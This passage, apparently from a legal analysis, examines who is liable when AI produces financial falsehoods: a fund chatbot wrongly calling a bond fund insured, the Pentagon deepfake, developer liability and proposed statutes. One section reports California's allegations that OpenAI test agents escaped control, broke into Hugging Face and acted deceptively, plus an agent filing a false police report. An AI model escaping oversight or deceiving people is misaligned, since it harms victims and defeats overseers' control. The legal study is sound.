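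A much larger figure than those in these reports has stayed in circulation. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces a tweet from The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, which said that the S&P 500 had fallen 30 points, resulting in a "$500 billion market cap swing". The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes this swing as $500 billion in stock market losses.

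The index data do not support the tweet's figure of $500 billion. The S&P 500 stood at about 4,190 and its companies were worth roughly $35 trillion in total, so a fall of 0.3% was about 13 points, or $105 billion. The tweet's figure probably counts the fall and the rebound together, since 30 points down and 30 points back up comes to almost exactly $500 billion. Even then, 30 points is more than twice the fall that news organizations reported.

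Most of the $105 billion was not a loss to anyone, because shareholders who held on recovered their money within minutes. Those who sold during the dip did lose money. Americans were then trading very roughly $1.3 billion of shares a minute. If the dip lasted ten minutes and prices were on average 0.15% too low, sellers lost about $20 million and buyers gained the same amount. An investor who sold $10,000 of an index fund at the lowest price lost about $30.

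#### Who could have sued

Those sellers would have had a reasonable argument on reliance, because the falsehood was public, the market was about as efficient as markets get, and they sold before the truth came out. They would have had more trouble finding a defendant. The picture's creator is unknown and may have wanted attention rather than a market fall. The creator could therefore argue that the hoax had no connection with the purchase or sale of securities, but that argument would fail if they had bet on a fall beforehand.

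The account posing as Bloomberg News counts as the maker of its statement under *Janus*, and its false identity is some evidence of bad faith. RT would say that it believed the report. Twitter was not the maker of its users' posts, and federal law generally protects platforms from suits over them. A $30 loss would have been too small to justify hiring a lawyer unless thousands of sellers had joined a class action against a defendant able to pay.

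### Separating a falsehood's effect from ordinary movement

Prices move all the time, so a fall after a false statement proves little by itself. Economists address this with event studies, which compare the actual price movement with the movement that would normally have occurred.

Take the outsider who published 1,000 posts claiming that the bond fund had frozen withdrawals, and suppose that the fund company's own shares trade on a stock exchange. On the day of the posts, the shares fall from $50 to $47.50, or 5%, while the market as a whole falls 1%. An economist would calculate as follows:

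1. Past data show that these shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, so the market explains a fall of 1.2%.
2. The remaining 3.8%, or $1.90 a share, is the abnormal return.
3. On ordinary days, the abnormal return has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1.5%. A fall of 3.8% is about 2.5 standard deviations, and a movement that large would occur by chance on roughly one day in 90.

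Economists commonly look for about two standard deviations, so this result would count as significant. An investor who sold that day could attribute $1.90 of the $2.50 fall to the posts if no other bad news about the company came out at the same time.

If the shares were more volatile, with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the same fall would be only 1.5 standard deviations. The study would then be inconclusive, but it would not show that the posts had no effect. Since *Goldman Sachs* puts the burden of proof on the defendant, an inconclusive study should not be enough to defeat the presumption.

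The Pentagon image is harder to study because it affected the whole market, so there is no unaffected market whose movement the economist can subtract. A study using daily prices would find nothing, since the index ended the day almost unchanged. With prices for every five minutes, the economist could compare the fall with the index's usual movement over five minutes. If that movement has a standard deviation of 0.1%, a fall of 0.26% is 2.6 standard deviations. A trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so a fall that size would happen by chance about once every three days. The timing is better evidence than the size, because the fall came just as the picture spread and the market recovered quickly.

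### Private answers and chat logs

A private chatbot answer meets almost none of the conditions for the *Basic* presumption, because it is neither public nor reflected in a market price. The fund company's customers also did not all receive the same information, since 48,000 of them got the right answer. A chatbot conversation resembles the face-to-face deals that *Basic* contrasted with modern markets. In those deals, courts decide reliance separately for each buyer.

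AI summaries in search results are a less clear case. If a search engine showed thousands of investors the same false summary about a listed company, the falsehood would effectively be public and could well move its share price. But James Keene found that such summaries change with the wording of the search and from day to day, so an investor would have to show that enough traders had seen roughly the same claim.

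Direct proof of reliance is much easier to get with a chatbot than with a human salesman. When a salesman lies over the telephone, he and the buyer often remember the conversation differently. A chat log records the question, the answer and the time, and the company can usually match it with the customer's account to see what the customer did next. In some logs, the customer may come close to stating reliance outright, for example by writing "Great, then I'll move my savings over."

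Logs prove that an answer appeared on the customer's screen, but not that the customer believed it. Frederick Riehl, for example, saw ChatGPT's false story about Mark Walters and did not believe it. The company also controls the logs and may delete them after a few months for ordinary privacy reasons, so a customer who expects a dispute should save a copy.

Good logs could make a class action possible without a presumption of reliance. Judges refuse to allow a class when individual questions would outweigh the common ones, and reliance is usually the individual question that causes the most trouble. If a search of the company's records can identify everyone who asked about insurance, received a wrong answer and bought within the hour, much of the individual inquiry can be done by sorting those records. A cautious judge might still want to hear what each buyer knew.

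The customers could not easily avoid the problem by suing as a class under state law. As *Halliburton* notes, Congress passed a statute in 1998 that blocks many state-law class actions alleging securities fraud. It covers mutual fund shares and applies to suits on behalf of more than 50 people. Each customer could still sue individually for negligent misrepresentation, as Jake Moffatt did. A $2,000 claim is within the limit of most small claims courts.

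### Presuming reliance on a chatbot

A court or legislature could also create a new presumption of reliance for AI. It might apply when a company designed its chatbot to sound confident, cite sources or win the user's trust. Or it might depend on what the company claimed, since a business that invites customers to "ask our assistant anything" should expect them to act on the answers.

Cases about human salesmen provide some precedent. In *Vasquez v. Superior Court* (1971), buyers said that door-to-door salesmen had recited a memorized pitch for freezers and frozen food. The California Supreme Court held that if the salesmen had told every buyer the same material falsehoods, a judge could infer that all the buyers had relied on them. The court later refused to extend that inference to the investors in *Mirkin*, who had never seen the false statements. A chatbot that gives 2,000 people the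 same wrong answer is closer to the freezer salesmen, and the logs would show who had received it.

Critics usually reply that such a presumption turns liability into insurance. Justice White made this objection in his partial dissent in *Basic*, where he borrowed another court's phrase, "a scheme of investor's insurance". He noted that an early draft of the 1934 Act would have let investors sue under one section merely because a falsehood had affected the price, and that Congress added a reliance requirement after objections. With chatbots, the worry is that companies would have to compensate people who ignored the prospectus, never believed the answer or would have bought anyway.

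That worry is serious if the presumption covers people who never saw the answer, or if the company cannot rebut it. It is much weaker for a customer who asked about one fact, received a false answer and acted on it minutes later. Calling that customer careless seems harsh, and the Air Canada tribunal refused to call Moffatt careless even though he could have checked the airline's policy by clicking a link. White himself accepted that a rebuttable presumption was less objectionable than a conclusive one.

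The version based on the company's claims looks easier to apply, because a judge can read an advertisement but would need expert evidence to decide whether a chatbot's tone was designed to win trust. But it would give companies a reason to advertise less reliability and add more disclaimers, without necessarily making their chatbots more accurate.

### The 500 buyers

Suppose the logs show that 350 of the 500 buyers asked about insurance and bought the fund in the same session. Together they lost $700,000. Their evidence of reliance is about as strong as such evidence gets, because they asked and then acted on the answer with little time for anything else to influence them.

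The other 150 lost $300,000 and have a harder case. Some may have come back a week later or bought by telephone. Before buying, they could have read the prospectus, noticed the words "Not FDIC insured" or talked to a relative who recommended the fund. They may well have relied on the chatbot, but they will have to testify about it, and the company's lawyers can question each of them.

Plaintiffs must prove scienter as well as reliance. The company's recklessness is easiest to prove for the 300 purchases made after the first complaint. If the same-session buyers are spread evenly over time, 210 of them bought after the complaint, which reduces the strongest Rule 10b-5 claims from $1,000,000 to $420,000.

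The 48,000 customers who received the right answer could provide further evidence, because they show what people did when they knew the truth. A quarter of the 2,000 misled customers, or 500 people, bought the fund. If 10% of the correctly informed customers bought it too, about 200 of the misled customers would have bought it anyway, and the false answer would have caused the other 300 purchases. Without more evidence, each misled buyer would be 60% likely to have bought because of the chatbot, just above the "more likely than not" standard of a civil case. Judges are wary of deciding individual claims on statistics alone, and the comparison would mislead if the chatbot tended to make errors when anxious savers phrased the question in a certain way. If the two groups had bought at the same rate, the company would have a strong argument that the falsehood made no difference.

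#### What caused the loss

Loss causation may be the customers' most difficult problem. Suppose each invested $20,000 and the fund fell 10% because rising interest rates lowered the price of its bonds. The company would argue that the bond market caused the loss and that every investor in the fund suffered it, including those who knew the truth. It would add that deposit insurance would not have covered a fall in bond prices even if the fund had been insured.

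The customers have a good answer to that last point. An insured deposit has no market price that can fall. When the chatbot told a saver that a fund was insured, it in effect told him that his $20,000 was safe, and the risk it hid is the one that cost him $2,000. Some appeals courts accept this kind of argument and let a plaintiff show loss causation by proving that a risk the falsehood concealed later came about.

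But the argument does not fit the pattern in *Dura* well. The chatbot never inflated the fund's price, so the price did not fall when customers learned the truth. The usual measure of damages is also a problem, because it compares what the buyer paid with what the shares were really worth that day, and the customers paid $20,000 for shares worth $20,000. They would need to persuade the court to undo the sale instead, which judges sometimes do when the defendant dealt directly with the buyer.

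Section 12(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which might cover the chatbot's statements, does not require buyers to prove reliance. It also makes the seller prove that something other than the falsehood caused the fall in value. On a literal reading, the fund company could probably do so by pointing to interest rates. A state claim for negligent misrepresentation may be more promising, because the court would ask whether the false answer could be expected to lead to this kind of loss, as it plainly could for a saver who wanted insurance.

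### Public enforcement and its limits

The SEC avoids most of these problems because it need not prove reliance or loss. It could bring a case over all 2,000 wrong answers, including the 1,500 given to people who never bought the fund. If the SEC identified the creator of the Pentagon image, it would not need to find an investor who had sold because of the image. It would still have to prove scienter and a connection with securities trading.

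The agency can also get money to victims. Besides making a wrongdoer give up its profits, it can collect a civil penalty and set the money aside for the people harmed. The SEC (2026) reports that it returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which WilmerHale notes was nearly triple the previous year's total. That averages a little under $3,000 each, so the agency can repay losses as small as those of the fund's customers.

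The difficulty is that the agency brings few cases. Of its 348 actions in fiscal 2026, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which seek to bar or suspend people from the industry after an earlier conviction or order, leaving 235 standalone cases. The total of 348 was the lowest since 1991, according to a Reuters review quoted in the Drudge Retort's *SEC Enforcement Activity Plunges Two Years Into Trump Admin* (2026), and 40% below the 583 actions of fiscal 2024. Civil penalties came to $343 million. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that actions against public companies fell by 71%.

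The SEC, meanwhile, received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick (2026), or nearly 120 for every action it filed that year. Many tips are duplicates or groundless, so the ratio exaggerates the shortfall. But the staff has also shrunk by 18% since 2024, to roughly 4,000 people, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. AI may offset part of the staff loss. WilmerHale expects a new analytics office at the SEC to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. Chat logs are well suited to such methods.

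The SEC would have some reason to pursue the fund company. It says it is concentrating on harm to ordinary investors, and in 2026 it formed a working group on retail fraud. Cases against investment advisers were also among its most common. But a $1 million loss is modest, and two-thirds of the standalone cases included charges against at least one individual. When a chatbot makes an error, there is no obvious person to charge until an employee reads a complaint and ignores it. The SEC is therefore most likely to act over the later purchases, where customers already have their strongest evidence of scienter. The 200 people who bought before the complaint may have to depend on state regulators or small claims courts.

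## Reaching the model developer and dividing the loss

The fund company may be unable to pay its customers, and customers who bought before the first complaint may be unable to prove that the company was reckless. The developer is therefore an attractive defendant, because it probably has more money and it knew from the start that its model made errors on questions of this kind. But private investors have little chance under securities law against a company that only supplied the means of a deception, so most attempts to hold developers liable rely on other areas of law.

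### Helping a fraud

The Supreme Court case *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994) arose from $26 million of bonds that a public authority in Colorado Springs sold to finance works at a new housing development. The terms required the land securing the bonds to be worth at least 160% of the debt. Central Bank was the trustee for the bondholders. In 1988, an underwriter warned the bank that local property prices were falling, and the bank's own appraiser thought the latest valuation looked optimistic. The bank nevertheless agreed to delay an independent review of the valuation until after the authority had sold more bonds, and the authority defaulted before the review was complete.

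The Court held, five to four, that bondholders could not sue the bank for aiding a fraud, because Section 10(b) prohibits deception and doesn't mention aiding it. The bondholders' claim therefore failed, even though an appeals court had thought a jury could find the bank reckless.

*Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008) protected companies that had done much more. Charter, a cable operator, was about to miss its cash-flow target. It paid two suppliers an extra $20 for each set-top box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter, which recorded the payments as revenue. The suppliers also helped disguise the arrangement with backdated contracts. The Court held that Charter's shareholders could not sue the suppliers. The shareholders had not known about the deals and so had not relied on them, and Charter alone had decided what to put in its accounts.

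The fund company's customers could point out that they read the model's words, whereas Charter's shareholders never saw the suppliers' contracts. But under *Janus*, those words are probably the fund company's statement. *Lorenzo* covers people who knowingly pass on a falsehood, and the developer did not know what the chatbot was telling customers. A general-purpose developer will therefore usually avoid liability in private suits under Rule 10b-5.

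The SEC has more power than private plaintiffs to pursue aiders. Section 104 of the *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* restored this authority, which is now in Section 20(e) of the 1934 Act. The agency must show that someone else broke the law and that the aider substantially assisted them. The aider originally had to act knowingly, but Congress extended liability to reckless aiders in 2010.

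Even so, a company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses rarely looks like an accomplice. In *SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York asked whether the helper had taken part in the violation wanting it to happen. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a different statute, but it favors developers too. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had given the group the same service as everyone else, and failing to remove the group was not enough to make them liable.

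The SEC would have a better case if the developer kept serving an outsider's account after learning that the outsider was using its model to write the 1,000 false posts about frozen withdrawals. In the deposit insurance case, the developer could reply that it had warned the fund company about such errors.

Congress has already made it easier to sue credit rating agencies, whose judgments other companies build into their products. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, investors can meet the "strong inference" requirement by pointing to facts suggesting that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. A similar rule for model developers would make scienter easier to plead, but it would not overcome *Central Bank*.

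### The Rytr case

Under an older FTC theory that requires no proof of scienter, a company violates the FTC Act if it gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to mislead the public. The agency used this theory against an AI developer in 2024 and then changed its mind.

Rytr sold an AI writing service with a tool that produced detailed, genuine-sounding testimonials and reviews from very little input. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC said that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake ones. The FTC's September 2024 complaint claimed both that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive and that it had engaged in an unfair practice by offering a service that produced reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy.

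Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that Rytr settled without admitting liability. The final order of December 16, 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials and imposed the usual record-keeping and reporting duties. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

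A year later, Ferguson was chairman, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told the FTC to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the agency set the Rytr order aside with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts the means-and-instrumentalities theory but finds that the 2024 complaint fitted none of its three recognized uses:

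- A supplier may give sellers deceptive marketing material. The complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used the tool to create such material.
- A product may be inherently deceptive. An honest customer could use Rytr's tool to produce a first draft and then edit it.
- A supplier may know, or have reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to break the law. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them.

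The FTC rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits. It also repeated Ferguson's objection that the theory would condemn the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's public statement that condemning a service because someone might misuse it is "inconsistent with the law".

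The comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil does not invent a customer's experience. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands of reviews. The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a better objection, since an unpublished review deceives nobody. The FTC could presumably have searched for some of the reviews online before it sued.

The withdrawal leaves the theory in place, and a later Commission could apply it more broadly without changing the statute. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than recklessness, so a developer that received proof of a customer's fake reviews would be at some risk. But the fund company's customers would get little from such a case, because the agency has found it much harder to obtain money for victims in court since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

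### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a product with an unsafe design or inadequate warnings, even if the injured person has no contract with it. Applying this law to AI-generated falsehoods raises the old question of whether words are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

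A chatbot has features of both. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the maker of a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let her sue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that it had taken a substantial part in building its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling never reached an appeals court.

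That part of *Garcia* matters to developers because a component maker is generally liable only if the component is defective or the maker helped integrate it. A developer that only licenses a general-purpose model can argue that the deployer chose where to use it. Warning a professional buyer is also often enough to satisfy the duty to warn, so the developer's warning in the fund example would probably defeat a failure-to-warn claim.

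A design claim looks more promising. Florida's suit against OpenAI rests on the state's deceptive-practices act and common-law claims, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, but some of its allegations concern design. The office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts and played down dangerous errors. PPC Land reports that the complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". A habit of agreeing would be a serious flaw in a model that answers savers' questions about insurance, and the developer is best placed to correct it in training. But the ratio doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong. The plaintiff would also usually have to show that a safer design was practical.

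The largest obstacle for the fund's customers is that their losses are purely financial, while product liability generally covers injuries and property damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but it would not cover a $2,000 investment loss.

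### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects the social network that carries the outsider's 1,000 posts. The developer whose model wrote them is in a weaker position, because the statute does not protect anyone who is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

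As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether text written by a model counts as the developer's own information. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters*. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or summarizing other people's material and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said much the same.

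Developers can reasonably counter that a model learns from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt, and that courts have protected automated search results that misled readers. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together the entries for two court cases, so a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Google was immune.

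But Google had only shortened a page that someone else had written. An AI summary that closely follows its source might deserve the same protection, and so might a model that repeats a falsehood the user pasted in. Nobody else provided the claim that the bond fund had deposit insurance, so the immunity probably would not cover it. Section 230 is therefore likely to matter less to developers than the difficulty of proving fault.

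### When the developer's own agents cause harm

A developer may also run its own agents, in which case no deployer stands between it and the victim. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law.

California bases its case on what people at OpenAI knew and decided before the break-in, without trying to prove that anyone there wanted it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take deceptive or destructive actions to complete a task. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs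 in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty Joe Hall described in "The vanishing defendant". In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would happen. California therefore has to explain why the company should have expected some agent to escape and do damage, but not why an agent chose a particular target.

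OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it hurts the company on foreseeability, because OpenAI should have expected a danger that every major lab had identified.

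The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance in California must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company may not qualify. The state answers that further escapes threaten anyone with an internet-connected computer. A helpful precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous.

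Barmann reports that the state seeks damages, but the title of its complaint lists an order to remove the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state could seek far more by counting each misleading statement to consumers as a separate violation, but the injunction would probably matter most.

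Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes an incident in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the state, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property.

Suppose that, in a similar incident, a developer's test agent escaped and falsely posted that a bank had failed, and the bank's shares fell. *Central Bank* would not protect the developer, because investors would accuse it of its own violation rather than of helping with someone else's. They would still have to prove scienter, and a general fear that agents might escape would probably not show recklessness. Investors would have a much stronger case if earlier test agents had posted false financial news.

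### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made an economic argument that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the others can save their money.

The fund company could have prevented the loss more easily than its customers could, by writing a fixed answer in an afternoon. A customer needs perhaps a minute to read the line "Not FDIC insured", but cannot tell which answers need checking. If all 50,000 customers had checked, they would have spent about 830 hours, and the chatbot would have saved them nothing.

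Whether the deployer or the developer can prevent the error at lower cost depends on how many deployers have the same problem. Suppose a fixed answer costs the fund company $5,000 to write, test and maintain, while retraining the model would cost the developer $500,000. If this is the only fund company using the model, it should bear the loss. If 200 fund companies use it, their fixed answers would cost $1,000,000 in total, and the developer could prevent the error for half as much.

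| | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer on the screen and any documents at hand | Whether to check the answer and whether to buy |
| Deployer | Its own documents, chat logs and complaints | Where the chatbot works, which subjects it may discuss, and any fixed answers |
| Developer of a hosted model | Its test results, reports from many deployers and, if its contracts allow, some conversations | Training, updates and access to the model |
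| Developer of an open-weight model | Its test results before release | Training and documentation before release, but very little afterward |

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that control over AI agents is more spread out than it looks. Agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other. A broker's API can reject any order above $10,000, whatever the agent's goal, so the business that receives an agent's request can also prevent harm. Desai and Riedl also argue that the training that gives models their values should include duties of loyalty and rules about conflicts of interest, which they say computer scientists have so far neglected. A developer that did this might produce a model less likely to mislead savers to sell them a fund.

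The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what people do with it, suspend an account or correct the copies already in use, and users can often remove its safety training. If the outsider wrote the 1,000 posts with a hosted model, the developer might have noticed one account producing a thousand complaints under different names, but it could not have noticed this if the outsider ran downloaded weights. The business that runs an open-weight model therefore becomes best placed to prevent most errors, and the developer remains responsible mainly for what it could have found by testing before release. Because the developer cannot take the model back, it has good reason to test more carefully.

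In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose dividing liability for deepfake scams among their creators, software developers and social media platforms. The creators are often anonymous, and Lui and Miglionico point out that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against fraudulent content but does not make them directly liable to victims. They would also require developers and platforms to obtain licenses. Sharing the loss gives each company some reason to act, but a licensing requirement would do little to stop a scammer who had downloaded a model from abroad.

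The cheapest-preventer test is hard to apply because judges seldom know what a precaution would have cost. It also tends to put the whole loss on one party, even when two companies each failed to take a sensible precaution.

### Dividing the loss by fault

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 offers a way to divide the loss. Before the Act, each defendant who had violated the securities laws could owe the entire judgment, so investors could sue an accounting firm or outside director with a small part in a fraud and press for a large settlement. Under the Act, a defendant owes the whole amount only if it "knowingly" violated the law, while one that was merely reckless generally owes its percentage share of the loss.

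Lobdell and Napolitan (2012), in *Apportionment of Liability Under the PSLRA*, set out the procedure. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides three things about each person whom a party blames for the loss:

- whether that person violated the securities laws;
- what percentage of the total fault was theirs;
- whether they acted knowingly.

In setting the percentages, the jury must consider what each defendant did and how closely its conduct was connected to the loss.

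Suppose a statute applied these rules to AI-generated falsehoods and let customers sue developers. A jury finds that both companies were reckless with respect to all 500 purchases. It assigns 70% of the fault to the fund company, which ran the chatbot and received the complaint, and 30% to the developer. The fund company owes $700,000 and the developer owes $300,000.

If the fund company is insolvent, the developer must cover part of the missing $700,000. Its extra liability would be 30% of that sum, or $210,000, but the Act caps it at half of the developer's original share, or $150,000. The developer then pays $450,000 in total, and the customers lose the remaining $550,000.

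Congress made an exception for small investors. *Contribution Rights in Colorado Securities Fraud Cases* notes that the treatment of an uncollectible share depends on the plaintiff's net worth. If the plaintiff is an individual with a net worth below $200,000 and damages of more than 10% of that net worth, the other defendants owe the entire uncollectible share. The same two thresholds appear elsewhere in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, in a 1999 law on Y2K computer failures, so Congress has already used the idea for faulty software.

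The exception would help few of the fund's customers. A $2,000 loss exceeds 10% of a person's net worth only if that net worth is below $20,000. In the earlier example, each customer invested $20,000 and still has $18,000 in the fund. To qualify, a customer would need to have less than $2,000 in other assets after subtracting debts. A retired saver with $150,000 would not qualify. Suppose 50 of the 500 customers qualify. The developer would owe each of them the missing $1,400 in full, or $70,000 altogether. If the cap applies separately to each of the other 450, the developer would owe them an extra $300 each, or $135,000 altogether.

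| Outcome | Fund company pays | Developer pays | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reckless and able to pay | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Fund company insolvent, no small investors | $0 | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| Fund company insolvent, 50 small investors | $0 | $505,000 | $495,000 |
| Fund company insolvent, all 500 small investors | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Fund company insolvent, developer acted knowingly | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

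The Act works less well for victims who cannot sue the developer, as is usually the case today. Lobdell and Napolitan, who defended companies in such cases, argue that the "total fault" should include the fault of people whom investors cannot sue, such as those who only aided the violation. On that reading, the jury could still assign 30% of the fault to the developer. A merely reckless fund company would then owe $700,000, and *Central Bank* would prevent the customers from collecting the other $300,000 from anyone.

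The trial court in the Enron litigation disagreed and required defendants to prove that an absent party had violated the securities laws and that the investors could have sued it. Under that rule, the fund company would owe the full $1,000,000. Lobdell and Napolitan's reading fits the wording better, because it refers to everyone who "caused or contributed to" the loss. But the Enron court's approach is fairer to the customers, who had no say in which model the company licensed. A legislature that copied proportionate liability for AI would need to settle this point, because deployers could otherwise reduce what they owe by blaming a developer that no customer can sue.

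Other claims divide the loss differently. The 1995 Act did not change the liability of sellers under Section 12 of the 1933 Act, so a fund company that lost under Section 12(a)(2) would owe the full amount. In a California negligence case, each company at fault generally owes the entire financial loss. A developer with 30% of the fault could have to pay the full $1,000,000 if the fund company had no money.

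### Indemnity clauses and insurance

The two companies' contract may shift the loss again. *Allocation of Damages Under the Federal Securities Laws* distinguishes contribution, in which each wrongdoer pays a share, from indemnity, in which one party bears the whole loss. Developers' standard terms commonly make business customers responsible for how they use a model's answers and limit the developer's liability to them, often to a year's fees. If the fund company had promised to indemnify the developer, it would have to repay the developer's $300,000. That promise would do little for the developer if the fund company were insolvent, and it would not prevent the fund company's customers from suing the developer, since they never signed the contract.

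Courts have long been wary of indemnity clauses in securities cases. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), the federal appeals court in New York refused to let an underwriter that knew about a false statement collect on an indemnity from the company that issued the shares. An underwriter that could pass on the whole loss would have less reason to investigate. The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows its model gives bad financial answers, although a court would be more willing to enforce the clause in an ordinary negligence case.

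Insurance may not fill the gap either. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions for professional liability policies, the type most likely to cover a chatbot's bad financial advice. A deployer should check for such an exclusion before launching its chatbot.

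Policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud once a court has made a final finding of it. If the customers prove that the fund company acted knowingly, it owes them the full $1,000,000, but its insurer may refuse to pay. If they prove only recklessness, the company owes $700,000 and the insurer may have to cover it. Customers suing a company with few assets might therefore sensibly settle before the jury decides what the company knew.

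## Drafting a liability statute: the bills compared

Existing law gives some of the fund company's 500 customers better claims than others. The 200 who bought before the first complaint will struggle to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, and hardly any of the 500 can hold the developer liable. Members of Congress have proposed several statutes that would change this, and California has enacted one, but only one bill takes its liability rule directly from securities law.

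### Section 7 of the FAIRR Act

In December 2023, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act. The announcement from Warner's office, *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023), presents the bill as a way to make regulators deal with AI-generated content that could disrupt markets, and most of the bill consists of instructions to regulators. The liability rule, in Section 7 at the end of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), applies to anyone who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model. The law would deem that person to have whatever state of mind the securities laws require for anything the model does. The person would also be liable for the model's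 actions as if they had taken them directly, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them.

Section 7's wording resembles the controlling-person rule in Section 20(a) of the 1934 Act, including the phrases "directly or indirectly" and "to the same extent", but Section 7 does not require a second wrongdoer. It would also settle most arguments about attribution, because a court would treat the chatbot's answers as the fund company's own conduct whether or not the company had "ultimate authority" over the words.

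The bill does not define "deploys". The fund company plainly deploys a model when it puts the chatbot on its website, and so does a trader who sets an agent running. "Causes to be deployed" could reach much further, to the manager who approved the chatbot and perhaps to a developer that licensed the model knowing where it would be used. The best argument against including developers is that a later sentence of Section 7 uses the word "developer", so the drafters could have named developers here if they had meant to include them. Barnabi, in *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation to require financial regulators*, also reports that the sponsors describe the bill as placing responsibility on whoever uses the model.

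Deemed scienter would help customers before trial as well as at trial. The 1995 Act requires a "strong inference" of scienter only where a plaintiff must prove a particular state of mind to recover damages. A customer suing under Section 7 would not have to prove one, so the requirement would probably not apply, and the customer could obtain the complaint logs much more easily. The other elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim, including reliance and loss causation, would stay the same.

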